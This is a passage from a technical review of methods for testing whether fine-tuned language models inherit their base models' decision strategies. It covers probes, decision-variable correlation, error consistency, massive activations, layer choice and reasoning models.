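A feature's strength for probes only moderately predicted its strength in fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.63. These probes used activations averaged over the whole passage. The prediction improved with activations from the final token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The size of the difference a feature made to those activations had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its strength in fine-tuning.

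Some results depended on more than how strongly the base model represented a feature. Fine-tuned models relied on planted marks, such as the random string, far more than the activations would suggest. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the labels separated confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when they separated confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. Naming the intended feature in the prompt changed what the model learned in most cases but barely affected the probes. When features were similarly strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model adopted.

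A comparison with other base models weakens the case for inheritance further. Probes at the final token of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B predicted the ranking of features in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. Although their pretraining differed, these models predicted the ranking about as well as Qwen3-1.7B itself did. The features a base model represents strongly do seem to affect which cue its fine-tuned versions adopt, but most of this influence may be common to language models in general.

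These results are provisional. AI agents did much of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher responsible thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) also found evidence in factual knowledge. It studied 17 relations, which are kinds of fact that connect one thing with another, and measured how close each was to linear in the base model's activations and how well the model generalised on it after fine-tuning. In each of six base models, the correlation between the two, averaged over three fine-tuning runs, was between 0.86 and 0.94. How linear a relation is in the base model is therefore a good predictor of how well fine-tuning will generalise on it. As with the text features, a control is needed to test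 whether a different base model would predict generalisation on the same relations equally well.

### When fine-tuning outweighs the base model

Among studies that use DVC, the strongest evidence against inheritance comes from image networks. Adversarial training adds pictures to the training set that have been changed very slightly to make the network misclassify them. Qian and colleagues examined nine networks fine-tuned this way on ImageNet. The networks' average DVC with one another was 0.69 ± 0.09 despite their different architectures, and their DVCs with ordinarily trained networks were much lower.

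The nine networks have different architectures, so a common parent cannot explain why they are so alike. Qian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks to a common solution. In terms of the cross-tuning design, models with different bases but similar fine-tuning agreed strongly, whereas Itzhak and colleagues found the opposite for cognitive biases.

However, Qian and colleagues did not compare each fine-tuned network with its own parent, and those DVCs could be high. For example, if two adversarially trained children have a DVC of 0.69 with each other, and the first has a DVC of 0.3 with the second one's parent, the formula that limited the correlation between two models' own decision variables allows the second child a DVC of up to 0.90 with its parent. It could therefore order pictures almost exactly as its parent does. Such a high value seems unlikely given how consistently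 the nine networks differed from ordinary ones, but ruling it out would require comparing each network with its parent.

Models fine-tuned from the same base model on the same data can also behave differently. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

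Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, that models fine-tuned from the same base model on such tasks fall into distinct clusters. On unusual test sentences, one cluster behaved as if it ignored word order, while another relied on simple rules about sentence structure. If the clusters use different strategies, the models can't all have inherited theirs from the base model.

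These results concern small, older models and test sentences chosen to expose shortcuts that the training data neither rewarded nor punished. The base model may have the most influence when it strongly favours one cue, while chance may determine which cue the fine-tuned model uses when two are almost equally easy to learn. The near ties among text features in Qwen3-1.7B fit this explanation, since repeating the training could also produce different choices among those features.

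### Reinforcement learning and the base model's abilities

Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for solutions that it already produces at least occasionally. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it teaches the model new ways to solve problems or only makes the model use existing ones more often.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

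pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the model becomes far more reliable, but the base model could already solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with rewards for correct answers solved more problems than their base models when both had one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce most of the trained models' solutions, and that the training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

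Other researchers objected to the measure and the amount of training. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. They proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and by that standard the trained models kept an advantage. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts the base model had.

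The dispute is about which problems a model can solve, so it bears only indirectly on whether fine-tuned models inherit a decision strategy. Fine-tuning could add no solutions that the base model couldn't already produce, yet still change which problems the model usually gets right. For example, if the success rate on one problem rises from 1% to 90% and on another from 20% to 40%, the model now does better on the first problem instead of the second, even though the base model could sometimes solve both. Correlating the base and fine-tuned models' success rates across problems, with many attempts at each, would directly measure how well this ordering is preserved.

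### Comparing kinds and amounts of fine-tuning

Yang and Chen's experiments allow the most systematic comparison between kinds of fine-tuning. They trained six groups of sibling models and correlated the siblings' scores within each group. Every model in the table answered the same MMLU and GSM8K questions.

| Base model | Fine-tuning | Versions | Median correlation, all questions pooled | Median correlation, average of the two test scores |
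|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct preference optimisation, adapters | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction tuning, adapters | 20 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction tuning, adapters | 20 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Instruction tuning, adapters | 20 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruction tuning, all weights | 5 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruction tuning, adapters | 5 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

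The last column estimates how strongly two siblings' average scores would correlate across new random selections of test questions. GSM8K has about a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so its scores vary more between selections. In the group with all weights trained, it accounts for 91% of the variance in the average. The column therefore mainly reflects agreement on mathematics problems. The estimate also assumes that MMLU questions are independent draws. When Yang and Chen instead varied which of MMLU's 57 subjects were in the test, the correlation for that group rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

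Models fine-tuned from the same base were more alike after direct preference optimisation than after instruction tuning. Yang and Chen infer that direct preference optimisation preserves more of the base model's pattern of errors. But they also ran it with half the learning rate, at most half as many steps as the longest instruction tuning, and only the smaller of the two adapter ranks. The resulting models' accuracy on MMLU varied only between 71.9% and 72.1%. They may therefore be alike because training barely changed them from the base model, which would produce similar models under any method.

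Sibling models trained on all their weights were at least as alike as those trained with adapters, with pooled correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 respectively on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The adapters had a learning rate five times as high, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The choice of base model made a larger difference, since the same instruction-tuning recipe gave correlations of 0.90 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.73 for Mistral.

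Across studies, agreement with the base model seems to fall as fine-tuning becomes more extensive. Yang and Chen's adapters were trained on between 8,000 and 32,000 examples, and those fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of about 0.90 with it. The instruction-tuned versions released by Meta, Mistral and Google, which had generally been trained much more extensively, had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.65 with their base models. The models, questions and prompts all differed, so the amount of training may not be the only reason for the gap.

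Itzhak and colleagues trained their models for far longer than Yang and Chen did. Their OLMo models processed about 700,000 examples and their T5 models about a million, counting repetitions. The researchers could still detect the base model's influence. However, they measured how similar models fine-tuned from the same base were to one another, and such models can stay similar while all moving away from the base.

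The number of training steps may not be a good measure of how much fine-tuning changes decisions. Among the 20 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, versions trained for 500 steps were about as similar to versions trained for 2,000 steps as they were to one another. On the smaller Qwen model, 2,000 steps of the same kind of training cut accuracy on mathematics problems by at least a third.

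## Where the tests fail for large models

Correlating the decision variables of a large base model and its fine-tuned version may hide inheritance or suggest it where there is none. Several problems can cause these errors, some of which get worse as models grow and others as models become more accurate.

### More dimensions than items

If a layer has 4,096 activations, the decision axis has 4,096 adjustable weights. Suppose the test set has 800 film reviews, and the readout must give exactly 1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative one. That sets up 800 equations in 4,096 unknowns:

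w · hᵢ = yᵢ

The equations have infinitely many solutions no matter which reviews are labeled "positive", unless some reviews' activations are exact linear combinations of others'. Each solution separates the classes perfectly but gives every positive review the same value, so there is no order within the class to correlate.

On new reviews the values vary again, but much of the variation is arbitrary. Suppose a parent and child share exactly the same sentiment feature, with a d′ of 2. Each also has 4,095 activations that vary independently, have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to sentiment or to the other model. The researcher uses the difference between the class averages as the decision axis. With 400 reviews in each class, chance gives each irrelevant activation a weight with a variance of 1/400 + 1/400 = 0.005. On new reviews,

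measured DVC ≈ d′² / (d′² + 0.005 × number of irrelevant activations)

which is 4/(4 + 20.5), or 0.16. Two models with the same strategy look almost unrelated.

The measured DVC is instead too high if the parent and child share the irrelevant activations but have unrelated sentiment features. The researcher fitted both axes to the same reviews, so the shared activations get the same chance weights in both models. The measured DVC is then about 20.5/24.5 = 0.84, although the true value is 0. This is the more worrying error for fine-tuned models, which probably keep most of their parent's activations. Fitting the parent's axis on one half of the reviews and the child's on the other half removes the false agreement but makes both axes less accurate.

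Reducing the activations to 25 components solves both problems if those components include the sentiment feature. In the first case, DVC rises to 4/(4 + 0.12) = 0.97. Reaching that value without the reduction would take more than 130,000 labelled reviews.

One study suggests that a few dimensions may often be enough to describe a layer's activations. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in 28 open models, which is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them with little loss. It was usually between 5 and 37, although the models had 768 to 4,096 activations per layer. Describing the same activations with principal components could take more dimensions, because principal components are straight axes, while intrinsic dimension allows for curved surfaces. A spiral, for example, has an intrinsic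 dimension of 1 but needs two or three straight axes. Joshi and colleagues also warn that their estimates are noisy.

### When the largest components carry no decision

Principal component analysis assumes that high variance indicates signal and low variance indicates noise (*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, 2018). Massive activations often violate that assumption in large language models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these as a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token position and largely the same for every input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once such an activation appears in Qwen3-4B, its direction hardly changes across later layers or different inputs. It therefore carries little information about any particular item.

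Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all the other components together held about 0.1%. A researcher who kept enough components to explain 99% of the variance in such data would keep only one and lose nearly everything the model had encoded about the text.

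Keeping a fixed number of components is safer, since the massive activation then takes up only one or two of the 25. The remaining components may still miss much of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models without very large activations in their middle layers needed hundreds of components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a small set of learned directions. With 64 directions active at a time, the autoencoders failed to explain 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first component, and 64 principal components left more unexplained. Their data came from every position in Wikipedia text, though, and activations at a single position in film reviews may need fewer components.

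When the reduction discards the signal that a model uses, discriminant analysis finds the best axis in what remains. DVC will then be too high if the child kept the remaining cue from its parent, and too low if fine-tuning changed that cue. Comparing the readout's accuracy with the model's own can reveal this problem. If a model classifies 97% of reviews correctly but a readout from 25 components is only 85% accurate, the reduction has probably discarded signal that the model uses.

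The easiest remedy is to leave out the first token, which happens automatically when the readout uses only the last token. This reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The last layer has a related problem. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that some of its dimensions take extreme values for most inputs and push the model towards frequent words. Principal component analysis subtracts averages, so a constant extreme value is harmless, but small relative changes in a very large value can outweigh all other variation.

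A researcher can also remove the first component before choosing the other 25. Delisle and Tan used this method to make sparse autoencoders more reproducible. In the affected models, only 4% to 39.5% of the 50 most important learned directions had a match in a second autoencoder trained on the same model. Removing the first component raised this to between 73% and 99.5%. Without this correction, a researcher who compared a parent and child by their most important directions could mistake differences between autoencoder training runs for effects of fine-tuning.

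A removed component may matter for the model's decision. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation avoids discarding a direction outright, but it amplifies activations that contain mostly noise. Choosing components by how well they predict the labels keeps weak signals, but the selection must use separate reviews to avoid overfitting.

Massive activations also distort comparisons between axes. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted directions for negation in several languages from Gemma-3 models. In the 4B and 12B versions, the average cosine similarity between languages was about 0.96, but a single outlier dimension substantially inflated it. The researchers set that dimension to zero before comparing directions. A parent and child are likely to share such dimensions, so a high cosine between their decision axes should be rechecked with those dimensions set to zero.

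### The noise correction in a network without noise

The noise correction suits brain recordings, which are noisy and cover few neurons. A language model's activations are complete and repeatable, so splitting its hidden units only measures how well readouts from two random halves of the units agree. The corrected DVC then estimates how alike two models would be if each had many more units of the same kind, which doesn't establish whether a fine-tuned model inherited its base model's strategy.

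If many units carry copies of the same feature, both halves contain the same signal and much of the same fitting error. The two halves then agree almost perfectly, so the correction is too small when the axis is poorly estimated.

Very unequal units cause a different problem. If one unit carries most of the information about sentiment, for example, the half without it must rely on another cue, such as length, so the two halves no longer measure the same thing. The proof of the correction also assumes errors of equal size in both halves, but unequal errors alone do no harm because they affect the numerator and denominator equally.

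In the earlier example of an unchanged child, the corrected DVC was 1.12 when the halves correlated at 0.8. It rises to 3.2 if they correlate at only 0.1.

Values above 1 can also arise by chance, because dividing by a small reliability magnifies sampling error. With 400 items, a correlation near zero has a standard error of 0.05, which becomes 0.5 after dividing by a reliability of 0.1. Qian and colleagues note that corrected values can exceed 1 when internal noise is high, although this did not happen in any of their own comparisons.

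The same procedure pushes values above 0 when two models are unrelated. The geometric mean needs positive numbers, so Qian and colleagues first take the absolute value of each of the four correlations. For unrelated models, these correlations scatter around zero, and removing their signs leaves a positive average of about 0.03 with 400 items. The corrected DVC is then below about 0.05 if reliability is 0.8, but around 0.3 if reliability is 0.1, which could be mistaken for modest inheritance. Averaging over many pairs of classes doesn't remove this upward bias, because every pair has the same bias.

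Taking absolute values also hides reversals. In the invented example from the first section, Child B's decision variables had a correlation of −0.63 with its parent's for positive reviews, which would become +0.63 after this step. None of the representations that Qian and colleagues compared had correlations close enough to zero for the bias to matter, but losing the sign could affect the results for a child trained to reverse one of its parent's judgements.

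For two language models, it's usually better to report the uncorrected DVC with its sign, and to get a confidence interval by resampling the reviews and refitting both axes each time. The uncorrected DVC will be too low if the axes are unstable, and researchers can't compare it directly with corrected values from brains. They can measure the instability by fitting a model's axis on two separate sets of reviews and correlating the results on a third, but this requires more labelled reviews.

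### Few errors left to compare

Error consistency is hard to measure in highly accurate models because they make few errors. Suppose a parent and child each classify 97% of reviews correctly and share half their errors. The expected overlap is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418 and the observed overlap is 0.970, so kappa is 0.48. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for tests of different sizes.

| Reviews | Errors per model | Interval for κ |
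|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | −0.02 to 0.98 |
| 400 | 12 | 0.23 to 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.43 to 0.53 |

At 75% accuracy, 1,000 reviews would give an interval of about 0.42 to 0.55 for the same kappa. Matching that precision at 97% accuracy takes about 6,400 reviews. With only 100 reviews at 97% accuracy, there is about an 8.5% chance that at least one model makes no errors, which causes the downward bias that Klein and colleagues found.

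Mistakes in the answer key push kappa up, and they matter more as real errors become rarer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reviews have the wrong label, and both models classify these correctly but are marked wrong. Each model also makes 20 real errors, independently of the other. They then share about 10.4 apparent errors on average, and kappa is 0.33, even though the models have no tendency to make the same mistakes. Rechecking the labels of items that both models got wrong takes little work when there are only a dozen or so. But checking only those items would bias the result, so the researcher should also check the items that only one model got wrong.

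Harder items can lower accuracy, but the model may use a different strategy on them than on the easy cases it usually handles. Comparing the models' graded decision variables avoids the need for harder items. If the true correlation between these variables is 0.5, 500 reviews in each class are enough to estimate it to within about 0.07, regardless of how accurate the models are.

The decision variable should be in log-odds, not probabilities. Log-odds of 10 and 13 correspond to probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.999998, which look identical after ordinary rounding. Near-certain answers were common in *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), a large experiment on how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question affects its answer to another about the same thing. In about two thirds of the 34,200 test pairs from instruction-tuned models, the model gave its preferred answer to the second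 question a probability of at least 0.99 when asked that question alone.

Log-odds can vary systematically even when the answer itself almost never changes. Armstrong used the similarity between two questions' activation patterns to predict how far the first answer would shift the log-odds of the second. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.75 for answers with probability above 0.99 and 0.53 for those below 0.90. This doesn't show that differences among very easy reviews matter in practice, and a high DVC on those reviews doesn't guarantee that the models agree on borderline ones.

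### Choosing the layer, token and prompt

A correlation between two models' decision variables is hard to interpret if one is read out before the decision and the other after it. To find where multiple-choice answers emerge, Joshi and colleagues passed each layer's activations at the last prompt token through the model's output layer and checked whether the correct option scored highest. In many models, accuracy stayed near chance in the early layers and then rose abruptly. The rise tended to follow a peak in the intrinsic dimension of the signals that each layer added, and larger models tended to reach this peak at an earlier relative depth.

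These results are correlational and cover only one-token answers, but they show that models don't all decide at the same depth. Reading both models too early may give a high DVC that reflects how they encode the text, while reading only one too early will usually make DVC too low. Testing every layer and reporting the best match also inflates DVC, for the same reason that searching over layers inflates CKA. Armstrong avoided this by choosing layers on one half of the subjects and measuring results on the other half, which leaves fewer items for the final estimate.

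Armstrong's study also included three base models and their tuned versions. The study placed a first answer, "Yes" or "No", in the model's own turn and measured the change in the log-odds of the model's answer to a second question. For example, "Is chess physically demanding?" might follow an answer to "Is chess a sport?" To locate the first answer's influence, the study copied the activations at that answer's token, at one selected layer, from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation.

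| Base model and tuned version | Pairs where "Yes" favoured a second "Yes", before and after tuning | Share of the effect that the copy reproduced, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Instruct | 63%, 44% | 0.91, 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, first release | 74%, 52% | 1.21, 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct-2507 | 74%, 12% | 1.21, 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, Instruct | 93%, 48% | 1.01, 0.35 |

In every pair of base and tuned models, the same first answer was less likely to produce a second "Yes" after tuning. The activations at a single token and layer also accounted for less of the effect, which suggests that other positions in the text already contained the information. Part of this drop may come from the choice of layer, which could differ between a base model and its tuned version.

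These results matter for test design because researchers often give base models several worked examples to make them respond in the right format. If the answers in these examples push a parent and child in opposite directions, they could lower DVC even when the models would judge each review the same way on its own. Armstrong's first answers concerned the same subject as the second question, so unrelated examples may have a weaker effect. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking about each review in a fresh conversation and varying the order and labels of any examples, but this requires more runs.

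The test can also exaggerate inheritance if it uses the same layer for the control model as for the parent and child. In the Qwen models, the first answer's influence stayed at that answer's token until 35% to 65% of the way through the layers. In Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral, it began to spread at 15% to 30%. A layer that suits a Qwen parent and child may therefore be too late for an unrelated Llama control, which would then appear less similar than it is.

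Changing only the system prompt can also have a large effect. Armstrong asked models to answer either as a member of the public taking a survey or as a helpful assistant. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of pairs in which "Yes" favoured another "Yes" rose from 12% under the survey prompt to 81% under the assistant prompt. Its attention heads' contributions under the two prompts correlated at −0.31, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 in five other models. When a model's contributions differ this much between prompts, a low correlation with its parent under a single prompt is weak evidence of what fine-tuning changed.

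A sound comparison would give both models the same plain prompt, then repeat the test in the fine-tuned model's usual chat format. Sharing a plain prompt removes a difference between the models, but the fine-tuned model may respond to it in ways its users never see. The correlation between the fine-tuned model's decision variables under the two prompts indicates how much of its difference from the base model could be due to format alone.

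### Decisions that unfold in reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. Each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next, so two attempts at the same question can reach different answers. A decision variable measured at the end of the prompt describes the model's state before it has written any of this reasoning.

A model's activations before it starts reasoning are sometimes enough to predict the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) fitted probes to five instruction-tuned models just before they began to reason. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing. AUC was at least 0.99 for judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction,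 where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 65% without reasoning to 90% with it.

Pushing activations along the probe's direction during reasoning changed the model's answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar evidence for decisions about whether to call a tool. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the first word of reasoning, and steering reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that activations within the first few reasoning tokens also predict whether the solution will be correct.

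A model's reasoning can still affect its answer even when a probe can predict that answer beforehand. On questions about anachronisms, Cox and colleagues' probes had an AUC of at least 0.988, yet every model changed more than half of its answers when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a misleading version. A parent and child could therefore have nearly identical decision variables before reasoning and still respond very differently to their own reasoning.

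Other decisions form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of the model's reasoning, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as that of a classifier given only the text. It reached 0.976 at the end, but by then the model had written its explanation, so the probe may have detected activations that copied the decision from that text.

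In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and recorded its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. They used one probe to predict the name the model was about to write and another to predict its final answer.

| Target | Probe accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Next name in the text | 96.6% | 23.4% |
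| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The probe could reliably identify the final answer only just before the model wrote it. It was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. A DVC from such positions could be high because the parent and child are about to write the same word, even if their decisions have little else in common.

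The pattern depends on the model and task. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions with a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next option the model would mention. They changed the model, task, positions and probe at once, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. They also point out that a probe may fail because it trained badly, so a low score doesn't prove that the model hasn't decided yet.

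A better decision variable for a reasoning model is how often it reaches each answer over many attempts. Suppose a model's chance of answering "positive" averages 0.5 across reviews within a class, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true correlation between a parent and child is 0.8, the measured correlation would be only about 0.29 with one attempt per review, 0.68 with ten and 0.76 with 32.

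The noise correction is appropriate here because the sampling noise is real and independent. The researcher can split the attempts, rather than the hidden units, into two halves. This requires ten or more full pieces of reasoning from each model for each review. The result shows whether the models order the reviews alike, but not whether they reason in the same way.

Researchers can give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same partly finished reasoning and compare their log-odds at the end. This takes less compute than having each model write its own reasoning, and it separates how a model responds to reasoning from how it produces it. But the fine-tuned model may never write text like the base model's, and if the reasoning already states the answer, agreement shows little more than that both models can extract it from the text.

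### Models that expose only their outputs

When a company offers a model only through an online service, outsiders can't access its activations. This rules out fitted readouts, patching, ablation and steering, so outsiders can't test whether a base model and its fine-tuned version share a mechanism. They may not be able to test inheritance at all, because the company may never have released the base model.

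If the service returns token probabilities, a researcher can calculate the model's built-in decision variable, the log-odds between the two answers, without any fitting. This avoids the problems with dimensions, components and layers. But a service may return only the few most likely tokens, and when the model is confident, the opposite answer may not be among them. The log-odds are then missing for the items on which the model is most certain. Dropping these items restricts the comparison to uncertain cases and can change the correlation in either direction. It's better to record a lower limit on the log-odds and use a statistical method for censored data, although such methods need assumptions about the missing values.

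If the service returns only text, repeated sampling can estimate the probabilities of uncertain answers but not of confident ones. Armstrong reports a median confidence of 13 in log-odds for Qwen3-4B on single questions. At that level, the less likely answer would appear about once in 440,000 samples. The researcher can then use only kappa or a DVC estimated from choices, and both need items on which the models sometimes disagree or err.
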